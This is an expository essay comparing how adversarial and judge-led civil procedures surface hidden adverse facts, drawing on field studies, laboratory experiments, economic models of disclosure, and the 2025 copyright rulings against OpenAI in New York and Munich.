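These arguments are hard to settle without a measure of how often each system gets the facts right. Gross concluded in 1987 that the data did not exist and might be impossible to collect. A lawsuit's cost and length are easy to observe, but checking whether the judgment was correct requires knowing what happened from a source other than the trial, and such sources are rare.

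The second obstacle he saw was that a fair comparison would have to include the cases that people settle or never bring. This matters a great deal for adverse facts. If the factory in version B decides that it cannot prove its claim and doesn't sue, there is no wrong judgment to count.

The best-known field study that Gross discusses is Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's survey of more than 3,500 American criminal jury trials. The judges would have acquitted 17% of the defendants, while the juries acquitted 33%. In civil cases, judges and juries found for plaintiffs at about the same rate. These figures show how often judges and juries agree after hearing the same evidence in the same system. They don't show which of them was right or what evidence neither heard.

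In *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement*, Spamann used World Bank figures and data he had collected himself to compare common law and civil law countries. He found no systematic difference in the complexity, formalism, duration or cost of first-instance procedure. German lawsuits may still be cheaper than American ones, since a difference between two countries can vanish in an average over many. But his finding suggests that this difference has less to do with the two legal families than the debate implies.

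Spamann also used a subjective rating of how well contracts can be enforced. Common law countries scored higher than those in the French tradition but lower than those in the German and Scandinavian traditions, so the result could be cited for either side. The rating also depends on many things besides accuracy. Creditors might be very satisfied with a court that enforces debts quickly, even if some of those debts aren't owed.

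No field study appears to have measured whether party-led or judge-led civil courts reach more accurate findings, or how many damaging documents each misses. Both sides of the debate have to rely on reasoning and professional experience.

### OpenAI in New York and Munich

Sometimes the same company faces similar accusations in both systems. In November 2025, courts in New York and Munich each issued a ruling against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a copyright dispute.

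In New York, news publishers and authors sued OpenAI in federal court for using their work without permission. The publishers wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to users, and a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversation logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were unrelated to the case and that handing them over would invade its users' privacy. It proposed to search the logs itself and produce the relevant ones.

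Under OpenAI's proposal, the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search, as the factory has to trust the pump maker's. The order for the whole sample let the plaintiffs' lawyers decide which conversations mattered, without having to know of any particular one in advance. The judge decided only that the logs were relevant, in part because even conversations without copied text could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. The order did not settle whether ChatGPT had copied anything.

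The Munich case was much narrower. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It had given ChatGPT simple prompts and got the lyrics back largely word for word. The regional court compared the answers with the originals, found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and concluded that the models had memorised them. It held that both the memorisation and the answers infringed copyright.

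GEMA needed no discovery to prove this because anyone with access to the chatbot could obtain the evidence. The Munich court did not learn how often other users had received the lyrics or what OpenAI's staff knew about memorisation, but it did not need those facts to decide the claim. The New York logs could help show how often other users received the lyrics, though obtaining engineers' internal discussions would require a different request.

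The two cases differ in too many ways to serve as an experiment. The plaintiffs owned different kinds of work and relied on different laws, and fair use raises questions about purpose and market harm that GEMA's claim did not. The New York case had reached a dispute about evidence, while the Munich court was giving judgment. GEMA could also choose songs it had already seen the chatbot reproduce. A closer comparison would need the same claim in both countries, and the claim would have to depend on a fact that only OpenAI's own records could reveal.

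## What have experiments found about hidden and unfavourable facts?

Since the early 1970s, psychologists, lawyers and economists have used invented disputes to study which facts reach a judge under different rules, and what happens to facts that someone would rather hide. Because the experimenters write the cases, they can list the facts that the judge never heard, which nobody can do in a real lawsuit.

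### Buying facts for a client or for the court

Defenders of party-led procedure often say that two partisan lawyers will between them find everything relevant. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this claim with 104 first-year law students, who played the lawyers in a criminal case. In the case, Zemp knocked his old friend Adams to the floor of a tavern and threw something in his direction, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The legal question was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allows.

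The students first investigated by using points to buy facts from the experimenter. They had five chances to buy and could take any number of facts each time. Each new fact required more points than the one before, because a real lawyer finds the first facts easily and the remote ones with more effort. The students believed their remaining points would affect their pay. After the last purchase, they chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Eight other law students had rated beforehand how far each fact favoured Adams or Zemp, so the researchers had an independent measure of which facts were adverse.

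The researchers told half of the students to advance one party's interests and made part of their pay depend on winning. They told the other half to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. Each student also learned whether the opposing lawyer was serving a client or the court. Finally, the researchers controlled the luck of the search, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side. (For students serving the court, "side" was just a label for one of the two parties.)

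Two client-serving lawyers stood for party-led procedure and two court-serving lawyers for "inquisitorial" procedure. A pair with one of each stood for a mixed system, which the researchers compared to the German criminal courts, where the prosecutor is less partisan than the defence lawyer. Their real-life model for the court-serving pair was Soviet criminal procedure. No judge asked a question in any version. The experiment therefore compares partisan lawyers with neutral ones, and it provides only indirect evidence about German civil courts, where the lawyers are partisan and the judge does most of the questioning.

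### Searching hardest with a bad case

| Student serves | Opponent serves | Facts bought when 25% were favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Court | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| Court | Client | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Client | Court | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| Client | Client | 27.5 | 19.6 | 17.0 |

Client-serving students searched harder than court-serving students only when most of what they found was bad for their side. They then bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the court-serving students. The other differences between the two roles could easily be due to chance, including the low number of facts bought by client-serving students with good cases.

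Lind and colleagues attribute this to the students' different goals. A student serving the court could stop buying facts after reaching a settled view of the fight. A student serving a client wanted to win, and could also stop early after finding plenty of helpful facts. But if three out of four facts bought hurt the client, the student had to keep buying to collect enough helpful ones.

In version B of the pump case, the factory has the weak evidence and would presumably search hardest. But the experiment leaves out the factory's main problem, which is getting facts from an unwilling opponent. Both students in a pair bought facts from the same pool, held by a neutral experimenter. The factory can search twice as hard as the maker and still not find a report in the maker's files.

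### What the students left out

The researchers measured selection by comparing the facts each student passed on with the facts that student had bought. On their index, 0 means the student passed on the same mix of good and bad facts, and 1 means the student passed on only good ones. Average scores across conditions ranged from 0.01 to 0.15 for students serving the court and from 0.81 to 0.97 for students serving a client. The students serving a client therefore withheld nearly everything they had found that hurt the client.

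The partisan students passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when they thought their opponent was also a partisan. This surprised the researchers, since a fight might be expected to make people more guarded. They suggest that students who badly wanted to win mistook some adverse facts for helpful ones. The questionnaire gives this some support, because students who overestimated how many of the facts favoured them tended to pass on a less favourable mix, with a correlation of −0.60. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the correlation could have other causes.

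Other evidence suggests that taking a side affects how people read a case. Spamann (2024) found that law students who had represented one side in an oral argument made biased predictions of the outcome. Reminding them that the role was over and asking for their opinion as neutral observers had no detectable effect on the bias.

This bias could matter for American discovery, where the lawyers for the party holding the documents decide which ones fall within a request. A lawyer who has spent months on the dry-running theory may honestly think an old bearing test falls outside the request. Sanctions for concealment would do little to prevent this mistake, because the lawyer does not believe there is anything to conceal. But neither experiment tested document review, and students may learn to correct for the bias as they gain experience.

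### How 25–75 became 36–64

The judge hears both lawyers, so one lawyer's omissions may not matter if the other presents the missing facts. The researchers therefore combined the students into pairs and looked at everything each pair passed on. In the table, the first number in each split is the share of facts favouring the party named in the first column.

| Pair, and the party counted first | Split among facts found | Split among facts presented |
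|---|---|---|
| Two court-serving lawyers, either party | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two court-serving lawyers, weaker party | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two client-serving lawyers, either party | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two client-serving lawyers, weaker party | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One of each, client-serving lawyer's party | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One of each, client-serving lawyer's party | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
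| One of each, client-serving lawyer's party | 75–25 | 88–12 |

When one lawyer was partisan and the other neutral, the evidence always tilted towards the partisan's side, by about ten percentage points. The partisan passed on only favourable facts, while the neutral lawyer passed on both favourable and unfavourable ones, so the party with the candid lawyer did worse. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary candour if only one side will practise it.

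Two opposing partisan lawyers cancelled each other out when the evidence was even, but helped the weaker side when it was uneven. In the uneven case, the weaker side's lawyer bought an average of 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, or about 7, were helpful. The opponent bought an average of 17, of which three quarters, or about 13, were helpful. If each presents only the helpful facts, the judge hears about 7 for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, a split of roughly 35–65. Had both lawyers bought 20 facts, the judge would have heard 5 against 15, the same split as among the facts each lawyer bought. The shift therefore came from the lawyers' unequal effort, since leaving out unfavourable facts did not by itself move the balance.

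The judge heard about the same number of different facts for every kind of pair, between 18 and 20 on average. So the partisans did not bring out more facts in total, contrary to the claim the researchers set out to test.

The two kinds of lawyer brought out different facts. In the uneven case, two opposing partisans presented about 18 facts, of which about 12 (64%) hurt the weaker party and six or seven hurt the stronger one. Two court-serving lawyers presented about 20, of which 15 hurt the weaker party and five hurt the stronger one. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying averages, and the totals did not differ reliably. They suggest that partisan lawyers exposed more of the facts against the stronger party but fewer of those against the weaker one.

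### Correcting bad luck, or hiding a strong case

Whether the move from 25–75 to 36–64 is an improvement depends on whether the facts found are a fair sample of the facts that exist. Lind and colleagues borrow the statistical term "sampling error" to describe a sample that is unfair for some reason unrelated to the merits of the case.

Suppose half of the facts about the pump support the factory, but the workers who could confirm them have moved away. The first search produces a 25–75 split against the factory. Two neutral lawyers would report that split faithfully, and the judge's picture would be wrong by 25 percentage points. Two partisan lawyers would shift it to 36–64, which is wrong by only 14 points.

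If the facts really do run 25–75 against the factory because its staff let the pump run dry, the neutral lawyers give the judge an accurate picture. The partisans give one that is wrong by 11 points and makes the maker's case look weaker than it is. A shift from 25% to 36% brings the judge closer to the truth if the weaker party's true share is above 30.5%, the midpoint, and further from it if the share is lower.

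A court cannot tell which situation it is in, because lawyers do not normally report how many facts they examined. A judge who knew this could make some allowance for the extra effort. The researchers accept that the protection has a drawback. They suggest that party-led procedure suits a policy of demanding overwhelming proof before anyone wins. That policy is easier to defend for a criminal conviction than for a contract claim, where one party bears the loss whoever wins.

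The researchers fixed the percentage of favourable facts in advance, so buying more facts could not reveal a different truth or correct an unlucky sample. That benefit is therefore inferred from what the observed shift would do in other circumstances. The experiment also ended before any verdict, once the students had chosen their facts, so it cannot show whether a judge would have decided differently on a 36–64 split. Some of the groups were small, with five pairs of partisans and five pairs of court-serving lawyers in the evenly balanced comparison.

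The experiment's most important omission for a comparison with American civil procedure is document production. Lawyers could not ask to see what their opponent had bought. In the uneven case, the lawyer with the weak side found about 21 facts that hurt that side, but the judge heard only about 12 from both lawyers combined. At least nine therefore stayed with the weak side's lawyer. A duty to produce documents would have given them to the opponent, who would have wanted to present them.

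Discovery would also probably have undone the shift. If each lawyer sees everything that either has found and presents whatever helps, the judge hears all the facts found, which split 25–75. American discovery might then produce something closer to the result of the court-serving pairs, even though its lawyers are partisans. But the weaker side might not search as hard if it knew that the opponent could demand the results. Much of what a lawyer's own investigation produces is also protected from discovery, so a real case would fall somewhere in between.

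### Prior bias and the order of the facts

A year earlier, the same three researchers, Thibaut, Walker and Lind, had tested whether hearing two opposed accounts protects a judge who already expects the defendant to be guilty, as Lon Fuller's argument about early theories implies. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes the experiment but argues against most of the researchers' interpretation.

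The case was again a tavern fight and a claim of self-defence. The researchers wrote 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the force was justified and 25 that it was not. College students acted as judges, and before the hearing the researchers led half of them to expect a guilty defendant. In the party-led version, one student sat at a table marked "prosecution" and read out the 25 damaging statements, and another sat at a table marked "defense" and read out the 25 favourable ones. In the other version, one person read out all 50, still sorted into the two groups. The judges then decided whether Adams's response had been lawful.

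For judges without a prior expectation, having one person or two present the facts made no significant difference. Among the biased judges, significantly more decided that the defendant was guilty when one person presented everything. The gap was largest in the middle of the hearing, when those judges had heard only the damaging half of the facts. The presence of a second person who had yet to speak seems to have helped them withhold judgment.

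Damaska, a law professor who had worked in both traditions, accepted the findings but doubted that they were about evidence, because nobody questioned a witness. The students received facts that they apparently had to take as true and applied a legal standard to them. He thought this was closer to hearing closing arguments, and continental courts also hear closing arguments from opposing sides.

Damaska's main objection was that the judges were passive in both versions. He thought the point of judge-led procedure is that the person who decides also asks the questions, so an experiment without that feature leaves out whatever advantage the method might have. The researchers knew about this gap but thought their version still came a good deal closer to real judge-led procedure. Damaska's view seems more convincing, because replacing two readers with one still leaves the judge listening rather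 than investigating.

He also noted that the experiment gave no way to tell which verdict was correct, so the biased judges who convicted may have been right. A procedure that makes judges less willing to convict should lead to fewer convictions of innocent people, but it may also let more guilty people go, so the total number of mistakes could rise or fall. Finally, the evidence was evenly split, with 25 statements on each side. A small influence can decide such a case but may have no effect when the evidence clearly favours one side.

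Even with these criticisms, the experiment supports a narrower finding that, in a close case, hearing two speakers can help someone who already leans one way. That supports the German judge's duty to hear both parties' lawyers before deciding. It is not evidence about whether either method would have brought out facts beyond the fifty in the experiment.

Damaska sketched a better experiment. The experimenter would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list everything a viewer could observe. He would show the film to people who will act as witnesses, and perhaps add one who lies. Some judges would let each witness give an account in their own words and then ask questions, as judges do in continental Europe. Others would listen to lawyers who have prepared their own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. Each judge would submit a list of findings, and the experimenter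 would check it against the film.

He expected that people with the right skills would be hard to find, since American judges have little practice in leading an examination and continental lawyers have little in cross-examining. He knew of a Croatian court that tried having the parties question witnesses in the 1960s, after its chief justice came back impressed from a trip to America. The attempt was poorly prepared and ended in a fiasco.

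He also foresaw that the two methods might produce different numbers of facts, since two lawyers each asking about what helps their side could bring out fewer facts than a witness telling the whole story. He proposed measuring accuracy only for the facts that came up under both methods. That makes sense for comparing ways of questioning, but for studying adverse facts, the ones that come up under only one method would be more interesting.

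Asking people which procedure they consider accurate is easier, but their ratings reveal little about how often a party loses because the opponent hid a document, since the loser will not know about the document. Ratings can also depend on the outcome. In the second study in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014), people's views of how much truth and justice party-led procedure provides depended strongly on who won, but their views of judge-led procedure did not.

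### Private facts and facts with a clue

A later series of experiments was much closer to the pump case. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) ran the experiments over several years and reported them in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. They gave one party a hidden fact that would discredit its own case. They called this party "Mr. Wrong", because he ought to lose, and his opponent "Mr. Right". They measured how often the fact came out and how often the decision was correct.

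In the party-led version, the two parties controlled the development and presentation of the facts, and the decision maker, called the referee, stayed passive until the end. In the judge-led version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the outcome. The judge-led version meets Damaska's main objection because the referee actively looks for the facts. The experiment also had a right answer against which to check the decision.

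The researchers then varied what Mr. Right knew. Under private information, only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact, and Mr. Right had no hint of it. Under correlated information, Mr. Right had a clue about what the fact was, so what he knew was connected with what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

When the information was private, judge-led procedure revealed the fact more often and led to more accurate decisions, but party-led procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue.

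A clue probably helps under party-led rules because a party who suspects something specific can ask about it directly, has a strong reason to keep asking, and can recognise an evasive answer. Under the judge-led rules, the referee controls the questions and may never learn of the clue. Without a clue, a party leading the questioning does not know what to ask an opponent who is unwilling to volunteer the fact. A referee is no better informed, but can put broad questions to both parties and follow up on whatever sounds odd. This explanation fits the pattern, though other features of the two versions may also have contributed to it.

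In version B of the pump case, the information is private because only the maker knows about the report. It is correlated in version A, where a former employee has mentioned the report. Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that the factory should prefer a judge-led court when it knows nothing about the report and a party-led court when it has a hint that the report exists.

The good result for judge-led procedure under private information does not carry over to ordinary German civil courts, which most of the Langbein debate was about. A judge in those courts is tied to what the parties allege and so has much less freedom than the referee did. The referee's control over the inquiry resembles that of a German administrative court, or of the American commissions Bernstein admired.

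German procedure also gives a party who has a clue more ways to follow it up than the experiment did. In version A, the factory can plead that the test took place, which forces the maker to respond, and the factory's lawyer can question the test engineer after the judge has finished. A party who is only a witness can do neither. The experiment probably overstates how badly a German court would do in version A, for much the same reason that it overstates how well one would do in version B.

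American law also differs from the experimental version in that Rule 34 lets the factory request a whole category of documents. The holder then has a duty to search for them, whereas it could easily deflect questions from an uninformed opponent. The finding that party-led procedure does worse with private information is therefore best read as applying to party control without a strong duty to produce documents. It may also apply where the holder quietly ignores that duty.

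Even with these reservations, the reversal is probably the most useful laboratory result in this field. It suggests that which method finds more hidden facts depends on what the other side already knows.

### When the fact stays hidden

Sometimes neither method brings out the fact, and the decision maker has to decide without it. Block and Parker (2004) studied these cases in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, using part of the same data.

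An economic theory by Hyun Song Shin predicted that party-led decisions would be more accurate when one side is better informed, because the decision maker can draw conclusions from that side's failure to prove its point. The participants did not reason this way, and when the fact stayed hidden, judge-led decisions were more accurate. This is only a guess, but referees who asked the questions may have learned something from the answers even without a confession.

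The earlier working paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), also reports that decision makers in the party-led system were more inclined to divide the disputed amount equally. This is understandable when they hear two confident stories and have no proof, but it benefits Mr. Wrong. If 100 is at stake and he deserves nothing, he gets 50 by keeping quiet whenever the decision maker divides it equally.

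A court that decides on the burden of proof would not usually split a claim this way, and the factory in version B would get nothing. Settlement is closer to such a split, because two parties facing an uncertain result often agree on a figure near the middle. If the factory settles for half without having seen the test report, the maker benefits from its silence in the same way.

People outside the courts seem to underreact to silence too. Jin, Luca and Martin ran an experiment in which senders could disclose information to receivers or withhold it. Receivers were not suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour fairly accurately, and how much they withheld depended on those predictions.

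Judges get little feedback of this kind. A judge who rules for the pump maker will rarely learn later that a damaging report existed. Experience may therefore teach judges less about what a party's silence means than about matters that an appeal court checks. The German rule that an unanswered allegation counts as admitted partly makes up for this, but not in version B, where there is no allegation to answer.

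### Experts who believed they had been hired

An adverse fact can also have less influence even when everyone has it. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment with practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who are much closer to real trial participants than first-year law students are.

The researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review offenders' files, and deceived some into believing that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. According to Big Think, everyone scored the same four files, which came from real past cases. They used two well-known instruments for assessing how dangerous an offender is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that 118 experienced experts took part at the outset.

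Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

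Earlier studies had found the same pattern in real cases, but as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out, case records show that experts are partial without showing why. Lawyers might choose experts who already agree with them. In the experiment, the researchers assigned each expert to a side, so prior opinions cannot easily account for the difference. In practice, lawyers may still choose sympathetic experts, which would add to the effect.

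Murrie said the researchers were surprised at how easily the effect appeared. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes ways it could arise without deliberate dishonesty. An expert hired by one side can come to feel part of its team, and may then give more weight to evidence that fits its position and overlook evidence that does not. Kötz described the same temptation when he recalled giving expert evidence in London.

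The experts had the full files, so the distortion came from how they read them, which is the last of the four steps between a party's drawer and the judgment. In the pump case, both sides' engineers might have the test report. The factory's engineer could read it as a clear prediction of bearing failure and the maker's as a routine caution about extreme conditions, and both could be sincere. Document production does not correct this, because both sides already have the document.

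The finding supports Langbein's complaint about hired experts more directly than any other laboratory result does. But the study compared two partisan groups, and a court-appointed expert might have other loyalties, for example to the judge who will make the next appointment. A risk score also leaves more room for judgment than many engineering measurements do, so the effect could well be smaller for a question such as how much load a bearing can carry.

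Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between experts led them to tell the truth and helped jurors decide well. Experts may still favour their clients under competition. An expert may avoid an obvious falsehood when a rival is listening, because it would be embarrassing, but still lean towards the client on every question where two honest experts could differ. Competition can therefore help jurors while leaving them exposed to this bias, particularly if only one side can afford an expert.

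## What do economic models say about silence, selection and questioning?

Economists model a lawsuit as a game in which each party chooses what to reveal, knowing that the judge will draw conclusions from that choice. They assume that the players reason perfectly, which the participants in the experiments did not, but a reader can see which assumption produces a result and work out what happens without it.

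In most of the models, a party can hide evidence but not forge it, so a pump maker could withhold a bad test report but not fabricate a better one.

### What a judge can learn from silence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) sets out the standard argument about hidden evidence. Suppose everyone knows that the maker tested the bearing and graded its endurance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), with each grade equally likely. The maker wants the judge to think well of the bearing, and may show the judge the report or withhold it.

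A maker with a 5 shows the report. The judge then takes silence to mean a grade between 1 and 4, with an average of 2.5, so makers with a 3 or a 4 do better by showing theirs. After that, silence can only mean a 1 or a 2, so a maker with a 2 also shows its report. Only a maker with a 1 has no reason to disclose, and the judge can infer its grade from its silence.

This requires a judge who assumes the worst of a silent party, but people in experiments were not suspicious enough of silence. The judge must also know that the maker has a report, as in version A of the pump case once the factory has pleaded the test and the maker has failed to deny it.

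In version B, the judge does not know whether there was a test. Suppose half of all makers never run one and cannot prove that they didn't, and that their bearings would have averaged a 3. Makers whose tests gave a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent, and the judge cannot tell them from makers that never tested. A judge who reasons correctly will estimate a silent maker's grade at about 2.6, so a maker with the worst possible report is treated as only slightly below average.

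Milgrom and Roberts also considered two parties with opposed interests. If both know all the facts, the judge can reach the right decision without being suspicious or even very clever. Any wrong decision hurts one of the parties, and that party can prevent it by producing the missing fact.

Lawyers who say that opposing sides will bring out the truth between them are relying on something like this result, but they usually leave out its condition. The factory in version B doesn't meet that condition because it does not know all the facts. A duty to produce documents can fix this, because a factory that has received the report will show it to the judge, who then doesn't have to interpret the maker's silence.

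### When one party probably knows more

A judge who is unsure whether a party knows anything can still learn from its silence if one party is more likely to know than the other. Hyun Song Shin's theory, which Block and Parker tested, is based on this idea. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who listens to the two parties with one who investigates alone. He found that the party-led method is strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator in the party-led procedure can choose which side must prove its case.

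In a simplified example, each side is equally likely to be right before the hearing. The plaintiff knows the truth with probability 0.2 and the defendant with probability 0.8. Each can prove what it knows but discloses only what helps its own case.

If either party speaks, the judge learns the truth. Both parties are silent in two situations:

- The plaintiff is right but doesn't know it. This happens in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all cases. The defendant may know it too, but says nothing.
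- The defendant is right but doesn't know it. This happens in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all cases.

When both sides are silent, the plaintiff is therefore right with probability 0.8, because a defendant who was right would probably have known it and said so. A judge who rules for the plaintiff whenever both are silent makes a mistake in 10% of all cases.

Suppose instead that the judge investigates alone and learns the truth half of the time, which is the average of 0.2 and 0.8. The judge has to guess in the other cases, and half of those guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 25%. The party-led method has the same error rate if each party knows the truth with probability 0.5. In this example, party-led procedure does better only because one party is more likely than the other to know the truth.

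But the judge must be willing to rule against the party that probably knows more. Under an ordinary burden of proof, the plaintiff loses if neither side proves anything. If the judge in the example rules for the defendant whenever both parties are silent, the error rate is 40%, much higher than when a judge investigates alone. The same procedure with the same evidence can therefore be the best or the worst of the three, depending on which party loses when both are silent.

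Shin's reasoning could help the factory even in version B. The judge needs to know only that a pump maker usually knows more about its bearings than a customer does and would normally show good test results, and doesn't need to know about a particular test. German courts use a narrower version of this idea when they count an unexplained silence against a party. But ordinary civil courts don't shift the burden of proof merely because one side is better informed, and a judge who did so freely would also rule against makers that had nothing to show.

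With compulsory production, the court learns the truth if either party knows it. Suppose each party's chance of knowing is independent of the other's. Both are then ignorant in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, and the judge guesses wrong in half of those, so the error rate is 8%. This is slightly below the 10% rate when a judge draws the right conclusion from silence, and far below the 40% rate under the ordinary burden of proof. Production therefore matters most in courts that do not draw Shin's inference or are not allowed to. It also matters when the parties are equally well informed, because it halves the error rate from 25% to 12.5%.

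### Paying somebody to search

Shin takes the parties' knowledge as given, but evidence often has to be found first, and nobody else can observe how hard someone searches. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how an organisation should pay for the search. In their model, two advocates, each arguing for one side, can cost less than one neutral investigator.

In one model, an organisation must choose whether to leave things as they are, move in one direction, or move in the opposite direction. There may be evidence for each direction, and if both kinds are found, they cancel out and things stay as they are. The organisation can't see how hard anyone searched or reward individual findings, so it can base pay only on the decision.

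Suppose each search costs 1 and has a 25% chance of success. A neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. The chance of a bonus is 25% after one search and only 37.5% after both, because the second find sometimes cancels the first. The second search adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 8 to make that search worthwhile. With a bonus of 8, the investigator earns 3 on average for work that costs 2.

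An advocate receives a bonus only if the decision goes that advocate's way, which happens when the advocate's search succeeds and the rival's fails. The probability of this is 18.75%, so a bonus of about 5.33 covers the cost of one search on average. Two advocates together earn an average of 2, which is two thirds of what the neutral investigator earns for the same work. If each search succeeded half of the time, a second search would not improve the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus would be large enough to make that search worthwhile.

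The neutral investigator in this example also has a reason to hide facts. After finding evidence that points one way, the investigator would lose the bonus by reporting evidence that points the other way. Neutrality doesn't prevent this if the investigator's pay depends on producing a result.

The difference in cost depends on the organisation paying according to the decision. If it could instead pay 4 for every finding, a single investigator would make both searches for an average of 2, the same as the advocates. A later article, *Partisan Advocates*, allows contracts that reward the information itself and still finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones.

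It is not obvious how this applies to a German judge, who earns a salary with no bonus for any outcome. A salary removes the temptation to hide the second finding but doesn't reward the judge for making the second search.

Party-led searching has a different weakness in that the parties pay for it. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that party-led procedure always has lower social costs for a given level of justice. Judge-led procedure may still be better because the state controls all spending on the investigation, whereas a party can spend only what it has. This would limit a small factory suing a large pump maker.

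In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates look only for evidence that helps their own side, so in the simple version they never hold an adverse fact. In real searches, advocates also find adverse facts by accident. If they must give these facts to the opponent, the opponent gets evidence without having to search for it, but advocates have less reason to look where the evidence might help or hurt their case.

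How much compelled disclosure discourages a party from gathering evidence depends on why the party gathers it. The pump maker tested the bearing to design a pump, not to prepare for a lawsuit, and already had the report when the factory sued. Ordering the maker to produce the report can't discourage a test that has already taken place. A maker that expects such orders might run fewer tests in future, or write less down, but it also needs to know whether its pumps work.

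### Two extreme items or the average of all

In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) treat the selection of evidence, once it has been found, as a statistical problem. Each piece of evidence is a noisy estimate of the quantity in dispute, such as the damages. In the party-led court, each side presents its most favourable item and the judge takes the midpoint. In the judge-led court, a neutral judge averages all the evidence. The parties have better information but the judge is neutral, and neither method is always more accurate.

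It may seem obvious that the average must win, since the midpoint ignores nearly all the evidence. Suppose, however, that there are ten items and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width 1 centred on the truth. This is a uniform distribution. Statisticians measure the typical error by the variance, the average squared distance from the truth:

- For the midpoint of the two extremes, the variance is 1 / (2 × 11 × 12) = 1/264.
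- For the average of all ten, it is 1 / (12 × 10) = 1/120.

The midpoint between the highest and lowest items has less than half the variance of the average of all ten. The uniform distribution has sharp edges, and the truth lies exactly halfway between them. The highest and lowest items are usually close to those edges, so their midpoint is usually close to the truth. Once the judge has these two items, the other eight add no information about where the truth is.

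The ranking reverses if the evidence follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. Most items then lie near the truth, and the two extremes are among the few that lie far from it. With ten items that each have a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.10 and the midpoint between the extremes has a variance of about 0.19. More evidence widens the gap, because the average improves quickly and the midpoint very slowly.

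The better method depends on what the most extreme evidence is like. Hearing the two most partisan experts works surprisingly well if every expert stays within professional limits and those limits are equally far from the truth on both sides. It works badly if anyone who looks long enough can find a wildly mistaken expert. Most disputes about damages seem closer to the second case, though nobody could confirm this without seeing the experts the lawyers interviewed but did not hire.

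Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, object that the judge in this model is naive, since a real judge would know that lawyers select the evidence. They conclude that the model can't be used to compare procedures. The objection is less serious when both lawyers can choose from the same ten items, because if the evidence is symmetrical and the judge starts with no view of the case, a sophisticated judge who heard only the two extremes would also choose the midpoint.

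The problem is much more serious when one side has seen less of the evidence. Suppose the ten uniform items lie between 0 and 1, so the truth is 0.5. The plaintiff, who wants a high figure, has found two of them and the defendant has found the other eight. On average, the plaintiff's best item is 0.67 and the defendant's is 0.11, so the midpoint is 0.39. The judge's estimate is therefore 0.11 too low even before random error, compared with a typical error of about 0.06 in the earlier case. A judge could correct this only by knowing how many items each side had to choose from.

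Compulsory production removes that bias. If both sides see all ten items, each can pick its best from the full set, and the midpoint is right on average again. The judge still hears only two items, so the weakness with normally distributed evidence remains, but it concerns the ordinary facts in the middle, which neither lawyer wants to present. An adverse fact like the pump report is at one extreme, so the factory's lawyer would present it first.

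### When parties can exaggerate

In the models so far, nobody could present anything false. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2020) lets parties distort the evidence at a cost. The parties dispute a sum of money. Both know the correct amount, but the judge knows only roughly what to expect. In a party-led procedure, at most one party testifies. If the correct amount is far from what the judge expects, the party that benefits from the difference testifies and exaggerates. If it is close, both stay silent.

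Emons and Fluet's 2009 version contains the details. Testifying costs a fixed amount, γ (gamma), plus half the square of the exaggeration:

cost = γ + ½ (amount claimed − true amount)²

A small lie costs almost nothing, but each further exaggeration costs more than the last. Suppose the judge expects damages of €100,000 and testifying costs €10,000. If the true damages are between €90,000 and €110,000, neither party testifies and the judge awards €100,000. If they are €130,000, the plaintiff testifies and claims just under €131,000. The judge knows how much a plaintiff in this position exaggerates, subtracts that amount, and awards €130,000.

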